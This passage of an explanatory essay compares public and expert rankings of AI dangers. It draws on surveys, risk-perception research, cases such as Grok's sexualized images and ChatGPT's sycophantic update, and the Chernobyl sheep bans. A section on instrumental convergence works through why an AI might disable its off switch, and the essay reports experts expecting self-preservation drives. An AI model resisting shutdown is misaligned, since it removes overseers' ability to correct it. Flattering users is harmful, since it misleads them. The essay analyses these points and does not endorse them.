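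Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but she is not unemployed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's result does make it less likely that many graduates cannot find any work.

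The disagreement over pay is harder to explain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found effects on employment but not on base pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found the reverse in 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. Real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where AI use was highest, with no detectable effect on employment.

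Part of the difference may come from whom they studied, since a fall in hiring among 22-year-olds could be hidden in the total for a whole occupation. But Edlich and Slok found the largest effect among service workers, a decline of 24.3%, and no significant effect among top earners. Wages at the bottom of the American labor market rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, so their method may be measuring something other than the effect of AI.

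Anyone who believes that AI has already caused mass unemployment is mistaken. But most of the poll questions are about the future, and employment figures from 2026 can't show that an expectation about the next ten years is wrong. Experts don't provide a firm standard for judging these expectations either. Fairlie and Wu quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman of OpenAI has admitted that he expected more displacement by now.

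There is therefore no good evidence that the public overrates the likelihood of future job losses. It doesn't obviously overrate their severity either, since Americans ranked jobs 11th of 15 concerns in YouGov's survey. The experts in the 2024 comparison answered before most of this evidence existed, and the widening gap among young workers has since made the evidence somewhat more favorable to the public's view.

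### Offensive and sexualized output

The best-known cases of offensive output involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and apologized. It is hard to say how much harm the messages did, and many readers probably saw them only because others condemned them.

A second case did more obvious damage. Around the start of 2026, users of X had Grok edit photographs of real women and children into sexualized images, many of which appeared publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

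The group extrapolated from a sample and counted images rather than victims. Some images may have shown invented people or adults who had consented. Even if only one in a hundred showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 30,000 images. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, harassment that affects thousands of people counts as "substantial" harm.

There is little sign that people overrate the likelihood or severity of offensive speech, although the popular account suggests they do. Polls rarely ask about it, and few people bring it up themselves. Some may underrate how severe it can be if the phrase "offensive speech" makes them think of rude answers. Others may already be counting sexualized images under deepfakes rather than offensive speech.

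### Do better-informed people worry less?

If ignorance explained the public's worries, well-informed members of the public should be closer to the experts, and to some extent they are. In August 2023, Pew Research Center found that 47% of Americans who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 58% of those who had heard a little. But 47% is still far above the 15% of AI experts who were more concerned than excited when surveyed a year later. Concern among Americans who had heard a lot about AI also rose by 16 points between December 2022 and August 2023, as public awareness of AI was growing.

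These figures cannot show that knowledge reduces worry, because people who already like technology read more about it. People who have heard a lot about AI also may not understand it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less were typically more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. The study is more about willingness to use AI than fear of it, but it is a reason to doubt that learning about AI makes people more comfortable with it.

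How much people worry about AI seems to depend on what they know about it. AI experts are generally less worried than the public, but in Field's survey the participants least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. Someone can know how to train a model without having read the arguments that it might be dangerous. The same person might therefore become less worried after a course on how chatbots work and more worried after one on how they could go wrong.

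Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who receives which information. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, while others described immediate harms such as bias, or benefits.

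In experiments, headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. In every case, people worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk. Such news can apparently raise concern about one danger without changing which danger people rank first. But the experiments tested headlines, which contain very little information.

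A public event at Harvard in March 2026 gave people more to think about. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 people gave beforehand and afterwards about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment:

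| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but that overstates the event's effect. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, and the average rose by only six points.

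Newcomers' estimates moved away from those of the self-described experts, the opposite of what the error explanation implies. Before the event, people's estimates were unrelated to how much they had heard about the subject. Afterwards, those who had heard less gave higher estimates. There were only ten self-described experts, and two of them lowered their estimates, so the experts' own movement could easily be chance.

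The event is still a poor test. The audience was self-selected and already very worried, there was no comparison group, and Kestin and Soares wrote the study themselves. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to. A talk by someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated might have lowered the same newcomers' answers.

That problem affects every experiment of this kind, since inaccurate claims can be as persuasive as accurate ones. Someone who changes their mind after receiving information may have corrected a mistake, acquired a new one, or just been swayed by a persuasive speaker. To find out which, researchers would need to test people's knowledge of the facts as well as ask about their fears.

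Deliberative polls try to address this by giving a representative group balanced material, access to competing experts and time for discussion. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on generative AI in October 2023, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. But the questions were mainly about how chatbots should behave, such as where they should get their information and how human they should seem, so the results don't show whether informed discussion would change how people rank weapons, job loss and misinformation.

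### What would count as an error about extinction?

Experts disagree so much about the risk of extinction that people who disagree with them are not necessarily mistaken. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers to which the Harvard study compares its audience, the median estimate was 5% but the average was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. A member of the public who says 20% is well above the typical researcher, but plenty of researchers gave similarly high estimates.

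Waiting for events won't help much either. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction over the next 20 years at 30% and another puts it at 1%, and both think the danger is spread evenly over time. The first would give humanity about a 91% chance of surviving the next five years, and the second about 99.7%. After five years without extinction, an observer who began evenly divided between the two views would favor the lower estimate by only 52% to 48%.

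Some errors can be found without knowing the true probability or waiting to see what happens, because a person's estimates can contradict each other. Extinction cannot be more likely than a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity, since extinction would be such a disaster. It also cannot be more likely within 10 years than within 20.

Brauner and colleagues' German survey allows only a loose check of whether the public's answers are consistent. On average, the public thought humans were more likely to lose control of AI than to be destroyed by it, which makes sense if AI would usually have to escape human control before it could destroy humanity. But averages can be consistent even when many individuals' answers are not.

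Changing the form of the question can also reveal how firmly people hold their estimates. At the Harvard event, only one of the seven ranges people could choose was below 5%. Someone with no real idea might pick a range near the middle and appear to believe in a 50% chance of extinction. The AI researchers typed in any number they liked. If the same people gave very different answers in the two formats, we would learn little about their beliefs from either answer.

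An estimate can also depend on a false belief. One person may fear extinction because he thinks today's chatbots secretly hate humans. Another may dismiss it because she thinks AI agents only do what they are told to do, which the break-in at Hugging Face contradicts. Researchers could ask both the public and AI experts for their reasons, correct any factual mistakes and see whether the estimates change. If the public's estimates fell towards those of the experts, whose estimates held steady, there would be a good case that the public had been wrong.

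A record of shorter-term predictions would help too, though someone who is good at forecasting next year's technology may be no better than others at forecasting the end of the world. People who follow AI closely have also made large mistakes. According to the Harvard study, AI systems could win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. An expert who dismissed the danger because of that forecast would also have been mistaken about the facts.

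## Does the gap come from different values?

Different values probably explain part of the gap between the public and AI experts, but the surveys show less of this than one might expect. In the best-known older study of risk, the public and experts described hazards in much the same way but disagreed about which features make something risky. In the German survey of AI, the two groups differed in how favorably they saw AI mostly because they expected it to do different amounts of good. A difference in values looks most plausible for job loss, but different beliefs about the facts could explain much of that gap.

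### What makes something risky?

In *Rating the risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked four groups of Americans to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power and handguns to swimming and home appliances. The three lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organization), students, and members of a business club. The fourth group was 15 professional risk assessors. Everyone gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so a rating of 200 meant 20 times as risky as that item.

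The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first. The experts ranked it 20th, and rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that they seemed to be using "risk" to mean deaths per year. Lay ratings followed them only moderately. For nuclear power, the potential for disaster explained much or all of the difference. Someone could expect nuclear power to cause few deaths in an ordinary year and still call it very risky because of what might happen in a disastrous year.

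Disasters matter for only a few of the 30 hazards, so the researchers also had all four groups rate each hazard on nine traits. These included whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is, whether it could kill many people at once, and how much dread it arouses.

Many of these traits go together. Voluntary risks, for example, tend to be ones that people understand and can control. Factor analysis is a way to find out how many separate things a set of ratings measures. The researchers began with a table of the average ratings for 30 hazards on nine traits. They then calculated how closely each pair of traits rises and falls together across the hazards, which gives 36 correlations.

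The method uses these correlations to find the weighted sum of the nine traits that captures the most variation between hazards. It then finds a second weighted sum, unrelated to the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and continues until further sums add little. Last, the researchers rotated the results so that each trait belonged mainly to one sum, which made the sums easier to interpret.

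Two sums, or factors, were enough to summarize the traits. Researchers usually call them "dread" and "unknown". The first combines dread with the potential for catastrophe and the likelihood that an accident will be fatal, and the second covers risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale on every undesirable trait. However, the method can only group the traits that researchers ask about. If they had also asked who profits from each hazard, they might have found a third factor.

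All four groups gave similar ratings on the nine traits. The experts agreed with everyone else that nuclear power was involuntary, unfamiliar and dreaded. But *Rating the Risks* reports that the experts' judgments of risk were unrelated to any of the nine traits, while dread, lethality and estimated deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the judgments of the League members and students almost perfectly.

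This is good evidence that the disagreement was about more than facts, but it may have been partly about what "risk" means. A professional asked about risk may answer with a death rate because colleagues use the word that way, but might still want stricter rules for reactors than for swimming pools.

### Mistakes, and doubts about the contrast

Lay people also seem to have made factual mistakes. The researchers asked how many times more deaths each hazard would cause in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of people gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25% gave answers implying at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. With 100 reactors running, it put the chance of an accident that bad at about 1 in 2,000,000 per year. At that rate, accidents of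 that size would cause an average of one prompt death every 600 years.

The comparison is a little unfair to the respondents. Prompt deaths exclude people who die of cancer years later, and including those deaths could take the total past 10,000. Some respondents may have included them, and others may not have trusted the official figure, but an answer of 100,000 or more is harder to defend.

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people also misjudge ordinary causes of death, overestimating rare ones and underestimating common ones. A second error was to exaggerate certain causes compared with others that kill about as many people. Only this second error can explain why two groups rank dangers differently, because the first squeezes estimates together without changing their order.

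Slovic later came to think that this early work had judged the public too harshly. In a 1987 *Science* article, he argued that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out. One such concern is whether the people living near a reactor agreed to have it there, which a death count doesn't measure.

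Rowe and Wright (2001) questioned whether there was much of a gap to explain. Their review of nine studies, *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones didn't separate expertise from social and demographic differences between the groups.

There had been even less research on accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, knew of only one earlier test, which compared 15 experts from various fields with lay people who were easy to recruit. They ran their own test with insurance underwriters and university students. Both groups did quite well at ranking lethal events by likelihood, and Wright and colleagues question the assumption that experts are better at judging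 the size of a risk.

Surveys on AI have the same weakness. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample. The experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Some of the apparent effect of knowing about AI may therefore come from age and gender. The experts also answered in English and the public in German, which could have affected how each group understood words such as "risk" and "useful".

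The dread pattern also doesn't fit AI well. In YouGov's spring survey, Americans were less worried about weapons and human extinction than about most other dangers, though both should be near the top if people ranked AI's dangers the way the League members ranked hazards in the 1970s. Perhaps AI no longer seems exotic to people who use a chatbot every day. Or people may dread extinction but think it too unlikely to worry about.

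### Job loss

Brauner and colleagues asked people how likely each development was, and also how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. The last question sets likelihood aside, which makes it one of the closest things in the AI surveys to a direct question about values. These are the average answers on four economic developments, on the survey's scale from −100 to +100:

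| Within ten years, AI ... | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Value (experts) | Value (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 | +2.9 | −33.5 |
| creates many jobs | +16.0 | −30.5 | +44.0 | −4.9 |
| increases the wealth of many people | +24.1 | −18.4 | +38.9 | −9.5 |
| threatens my professional future | −28.0 | −17.8 | −8.7 | −27.7 |

The experts considered the destruction of many jobs at least as likely as the public did, but they were nearly neutral about it, while the public thought it clearly bad. The two groups rated the personal risk almost the same (46.4 among experts and 48.7 among the public), but the experts thought the job losses would be useful (+13.0) and the public thought they wouldn't (−13.6).

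The experts may have rated job losses as less bad because they expected different consequences, not because they care less about people who lose their jobs. They expected AI to create many jobs and to make many people wealthier, and the public expected neither. An expert who thinks AI will change office work as tractors changed farm work may see lost jobs as a stage on the way to better ones. That expert could give job losses a neutral rating and still be as troubled as anyone by lasting mass unemployment.

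The survey can't settle this because it has too little data to show whether the experts who expected new jobs were the ones who were relaxed about losing old ones. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 developments, so only about five of the 119 experts would have rated both items.

The public's ratings are also an imperfect measure of its values. On average, people rated AI creating many jobs as slightly negative and AI increasing the wealth of many people as a little worse, though hardly anyone objects to jobs or wealth. Some respondents were probably expressing a general dislike of AI or dismissing a prediction they found absurd. If so, part of their −33.5 rating for job destruction reflects those reactions rather than their views about jobs.

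A better survey would tell respondents the outcome instead of leaving them to predict it. It could ask how bad it would be if AI eliminated a million jobs and those workers found nothing else, and then how bad it would be if they all found equally well-paid work within a year. If the public and experts gave similar answers to both questions, their disagreement about job loss would come from different predictions, but if experts still rated the same outcomes as less bad, it would come from different values.

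### The weight each group gives to risk

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how heavily each group weighs risks and benefits in its overall view of AI. For each group, they found the formula that best predicts a person's average value rating from their average risk and benefit ratings.

Experts who saw 10 points more risk, but the same benefit, rated AI about 2 points lower, compared with 3.6 points lower among the public. An extra 10 points of benefit went with a rating 6.2 points higher among experts and 7.0 points higher among the public. Benefits therefore counted about three times as much as risks for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make experts less sensitive to its risks, or that the public may focus on the downsides because it knows less.

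The different weights do not explain why the public takes a dimmer view of AI, however. The public's average ratings were 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit. Putting those two numbers into the experts' formula gives a value of about −20, and the public's actual average was −19.7. If the public had weighed risks and benefits exactly as the experts do, its overall view of AI would have been practically the same. (The experts' formula starts from a lower baseline, which cancels out the lighter weight on risk.)

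The gap comes instead from the ratings that go into the formula. Roughly three quarters of it comes from the benefits, which the experts rated about 20 points higher than the public did.

Comparing developments is also more useful than comparing people for finding out how a group ranks dangers. When Brauner and colleagues compared developments, experts and the public treated risk almost identically. A development rated 10 points riskier scored 4.8 points lower in value among experts and 5.0 points lower among the public. An extra 10 points of benefit added 8.0 points among experts and 7.1 among the public.

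Job destruction is a partial exception. Given how risky and how useful the experts thought it was, their formula predicts a value of about −19, well below the +2.9 they gave. The public's formula predicts about −33, which matches what the public gave. So the two groups may differ in their values here, not just in their beliefs about risks and benefits. But only about 25 experts rated this item, so the 22-point gap between their predicted and actual values could be chance.

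These calculations assume that people first judge risks and benefits and then form an overall view. But the overall view may come first, so that people who dislike AI rate it worse on every question. Calling something "useful" is also partly a value judgment. A hospital manager and a nurse could agree on exactly what a diagnostic system will do and still disagree about how useful that is.

### Values in the experts' rankings

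Experts can't rank dangers without making value judgments either. Saeri and colleagues cite the advice of ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, to prioritize risks by their impact weighted by likelihood. Under that rule, one certain death counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. That is a moral position, though many people find it reasonable. Someone also has to decide how to compare different kinds of impact.

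The severity scale in their Delphi study sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which equates each death with a loss of $100,000. The US Department of Transportation currently values preventing a death at $14.2 million, 142 times as much. At that rate, a million deaths would equal a loss of $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion would equal about 7,000 deaths.

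Economists call the official figure the value of a statistical life. According to the Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, it is based on research into how much people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total to save, on average, one of their lives.

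The dollar value implied for a death also changes from one level of the Delphi scale to the next. "Substantial" harm has an upper limit of 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty. "Severe" harm has an upper limit of a million deaths or $10 billion, or $10,000 per death.

Saeri and colleagues needed one scale for harms as different as deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy, and they used the best one they could find. They weren't trying to assign a monetary value to life. They acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. For example, an authoritarian government that nobody can remove might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also warn that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe.

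The low dollar value assigned to each death probably affects the results. If the financial threshold had been $14.2 trillion, panelists would presumably have given "inequality & unemployment" a lower chance of catastrophe, while their estimates for weapons might have changed less.

Averaging the levels involves another judgment, because it treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. That is partly why false information scored almost as high as dangerous capabilities, even though panelists thought it was much less likely to cause a catastrophe.

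The scale also reflects a view about whose suffering counts, since it doesn't directly cover harm to animals or AI systems. The survey did ask about risks to the welfare of AI systems, and told panelists to adapt the scale's definitions for human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and the study leaves the result out of its main chart.

Government agencies make similar judgments, and sometimes reverse them. The US consumer safety agency used to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but withdrew that guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A month earlier, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the lives its clean air rules save, which has the same effect in a cost-benefit comparison as valuing them at zero. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026)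 reports that the agency considered its past estimates too uncertain. The Salata Institute replies that a wide range is more useful than no number.

### How values can reverse a ranking

Two people who agree on every fact can still rank dangers differently. Suppose that bad advice from chatbots contributes to 300 deaths a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 in 2,500 chance that someone uses AI to release a pathogen that kills a million people, which works out at an average of 400 deaths a year. (Both figures are invented.) The table scores the two dangers under different moral rules:

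| Rule | Bad advice | Pathogen | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every expected death counts equally | 300 | 400 | Pathogen |
| Deaths already happening count double | 600 | 400 | Bad advice |
| Deaths in a catastrophe count triple | 300 | 1,200 | Pathogen |
| Both adjustments | 600 | 1,200 | Pathogen |

A person might prioritize present victims because they are certain to exist, or because a company that is harming people now has a duty to stop before it turns to anything else. But someone who follows this rule would save the 300 people even if the same effort could prevent an average of 500 deaths from the pathogen.

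Giving extra weight to deaths in a catastrophe can also mean accepting more deaths on average. Someone who counts those deaths triple would pass up a measure certain to save 300 lives for one that prevents catastrophes and saves a little over 100 on average. The usual defense is that a million deaths at once would also overwhelm hospitals and perhaps bring down governments. That is a good reason to worry more about catastrophes, but it is a factual claim, and it means the original count left out some of the harm. Anyone who adds that harm back in should be careful not to count it twice.

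Changing the facts can reverse the ranking as easily as changing the values can. If the chance of the pathogen were 1 in 5,000, it would cause an average of 200 deaths a year, and even someone who counts every death equally would put bad advice first. The ranking alone doesn't show whether a person who puts bad advice first is especially concerned about present victims or just thinks pathogens are unlikely.

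In this example, values affect the ranking only if the chance of the pathogen is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,700 a year, roughly a sixfold range. All four rules put the pathogen first above that range, and none does below it. Giving catastrophes even more weight would widen the range, but experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by far more than a factor of six. For the rarest and worst dangers, then, disagreement about the facts may affect people's rankings more than disagreement about values.

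### Do lay priorities deserve respect?

Such differences in ranking matter because an agency with a limited budget has to decide whose ranking to follow. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom describes a 1987 EPA study in which experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public put chemical waste and water pollution first and ranked indoor air pollution much lower.

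Slovic's defense of the public applies well to this case. Radon seeps naturally from the ground into people's homes, whereas chemical waste comes from a company that profits while its neighbors carry the risk. A person can know radon kills more people and still think the government's first job is to stop some citizens from endangering others.

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of this view. In a 2002 article, he argued that strong emotions lead to "probability neglect", in which people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the typical amounts were $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance.

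The $7 and the $10 don't seem to reflect a considered judgment about shocks. People may have been paying to avoid anxiety, which a 1% chance may cause almost as much as a 99% chance does. Even then, their anxiety would be a poor guide for regulators, who can often reduce a danger but seldom eliminate it. If fear hardly depends on the probability, cutting a risk in half would cost a lot and reassure almost nobody. Sunstein worries that governments that follow such fears will spend money on frightening dangers when it could save more lives elsewhere.

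Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, replied to Sunstein in a 2006 review with Slovic and others. They argued that people judge dangers partly by their view of how society should work. Someone who distrusts big business is more inclined to believe that its products are dangerous, and someone who prizes individual freedom is more inclined to believe that they are safe. Experts have such views too, so a government that lets them overrule the public's "errors" may be taking sides in a dispute about values while claiming only to follow the science.

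Sunstein agreed that culture affects what people fear, but replied that this often happens because people get their facts from those around them. He thought a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but has no duty to act on their mistaken beliefs, even when a whole group shares them.

Kahan's argument is also a problem for anyone who wants to defer to the public. If people's values shape their factual beliefs, their fears will reflect factual mistakes as well as values. On AI, though, Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are than in which dangers they put first.

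Friedman's survey, in which Americans ranked smoking first for deaths but only 68th for worry, is some of the best evidence for Slovic's side. Respondents can't have been underrating smoking's death toll, so something else must explain why they weren't more worried. Most likely, they thought of smoking as a choice people make for themselves. Sunstein's theory of probability neglect doesn't explain this, because the respondents had the facts right.

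A priority deserves more respect if people keep it after seeing the best available figures and apply it consistently, even to dangers that don't frighten them. For example, someone who gives priority to harms people didn't choose should care about a biased hiring system as well as a killer robot. The public's concern about job loss might well pass this test, since people can know that total employment is holding up and still think it unfair for young workers to be harmed by a change that enriches others.

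Sunstein's objection that the public neglects probability is harder to apply to the gravest dangers from AI, because experts don't agree on how probable those dangers are. Sunstein has also defended extra precautions against some catastrophes whose probability is unknown, so he and Slovic might not disagree much about pandemics caused with the help of AI.

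## What do experts miss?

AI experts have probably underrated the danger chatbots pose to people's relationships, which worries the public more than it worries them. The evidence is new, though, and the measured effect is small. On most other subjects, it is hard to show that experts have missed a danger, because experts in different jobs disagree and nobody yet knows who is right. Safety researchers have also foreseen some dangers, describing deception and autonomous action years before anyone observed either in a modern AI system.

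### Who the experts are and who pays them

Men and women who work on AI view it differently. Among the American AI experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed in 2024, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI. Women were also far more worried about bias, inaccurate information and misuse of personal data, though men and women were similarly worried about job loss. In the general public, men and women differed little on most of these concerns.

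Most AI experts are men, so surveys of experts mostly measure men's views. This imbalance explains only a little of the gap with the public. Overall, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, which implies that about three quarters of them were men. If half had been women, about 42% would have been more excited than concerned, still nearly four times the public's 11%.

Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The public's figure was 59%, so experts at companies are the ones who differ on this question. They may have seen careful work that outsiders never hear about. It may also be that people who distrust AI companies avoid working for them, and that people who own shares in one prefer to think well of it.

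A study of toxicologists gives a better idea of how an employer might affect technical judgment. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. Toxicologists in industry considered chemicals more benign than toxicologists at universities or in government did.

The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than other experts that animal tests predict effects on people. But when a test indicated that a chemical causes cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to people. Their trust in the tests seems to have depended on whether the result was welcome. *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, a survey of British toxicologists, also found that those in industry viewed chemicals more favorably than those at universities. In Canada, *Intuitive Toxicology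 II* found that toxicologists' technical judgments were related to their employer, gender and worldview.

The public made the opposite mistake. People's trust in animal tests rose sharply when they heard that a test had found a cancer risk. The shorter version of *Intuitive Toxicology* adds that in a national sample, fewer than a quarter understood that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person likely to get cancer, and 30% did not agree that a lifetime risk of 1 in 10 million was too small to worry about. In the US population at the time, roughly 250 million people, a risk of that size would cause about 25 cases of cancer over everyone's lifetimes.

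The same suspicion applies to people who warn about AI. Safety researchers have jobs because AI might be dangerous, which gives them a motive to believe that it is.

### Arguments outside their specialty

Instrumental convergence is one of the main arguments for taking catastrophic risk seriously. The argument is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these are useful for achieving almost any goal.

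Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running and no chance if someone switches it off. If there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off, its chance of success is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Disabling the off switch raises this to 90%, whatever the task is. A system that always picks the action most likely to succeed would therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

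The argument holds only if the system plans ahead, understands that people can switch it off, and has some way to prevent it. Its training must also have failed to make it accept being switched off. Skeptics can reject any of these assumptions, but they have to know the argument to do so.

Many AI experts are apparently unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. In Field's survey, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the figure was 70% among academics. Forty-three percent of all participants thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Those who knew instrumental convergence well were less likely to believe that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%).

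It is less clear that ignorance causes the skepticism. The correlation between knowing the concept and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in participants' skepticism.

Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Their views hardly changed. Only 87 people reached this stage, too few to detect a small effect, and a short excerpt doesn't teach much. But the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if someone explained the argument to them.

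People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the participants (51%) expected sufficiently advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.

Safety researchers were less familiar than other participants with some standard machine-learning concepts, such as Markov random fields, a way to model dependencies among many uncertain quantities. That method has little to do with whether a chatbot is dangerous, but someone who knows why an agent might resist being switched off may know less about how engineers build and train one.

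### Harms that are hard to count

Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the top concerns of Saeri and colleagues' panelists but only 20th by severity. The study defines overreliance to include emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties, as well as trusting AI when doing so is unsafe.

None of the ten areas of harm on the study's severity scale covers mental health, relationships or lost skills, so a panelist who thought chatbots were making people lonely had to count this as some other kind of harm. One panelist counted the money at stake when lawyers file briefs citing court cases that an AI invented. Another, commenting on the related risk of losing human autonomy, gave a 10% chance of severe harm, partly because people had linked suicides to the use of chatbots as therapists.

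Health researchers can measure such harms in years of healthy life lost. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares illnesses around the world, counts a year with mild depression as a loss of 0.145 healthy years. If AI companions gave a million people mild depression for a year (an invented figure), the loss would be 145,000 healthy years. A person who dies at 20 loses about 60 years, so the harm would equal about 2,400 such deaths. On the Delphi scale, 2,400 deaths would count as "severe", the second-highest level, but a million cases of depression would have no clear rating.

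Saeri and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between 8th and 20th place. Panelists may have cared about harms that the scale doesn't fully capture. Or the risk may have seemed more striking to panelists outside the field, who could name it as a top concern but did not rate its severity. If so, the panelists who knew most about overreliance were less alarmed by it than the others.

The panel gave all 24 risks, including the one in 20th place, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments make reasonable efforts to prevent it. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panelists may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the highest levels of the scale than a gradual social change doing so.

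AI companies can also miss harms they don't measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had done well in automated tests and that users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It relied on the favorable results and released the update, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI also learned that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

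### What the sheep farmers knew

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of northern England, Wales and Scotland. On June 20, the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in northwest England, and in North Wales. Officials expected the ban to last three weeks, but Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the last restrictions ended in June 2012, 26 years later.

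The three-week estimate started from the fact that lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the level in their meat halves about every 12 days. Officials had found lamb with radioactivity of 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. If a lamb took in no more caesium, its meat would fall to the limit in about a week and to about 450 becquerels per kilogram in three weeks.

But the lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had assumed that the soil would bind it, as clay does in the lowlands. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile, and the grass kept absorbing it.

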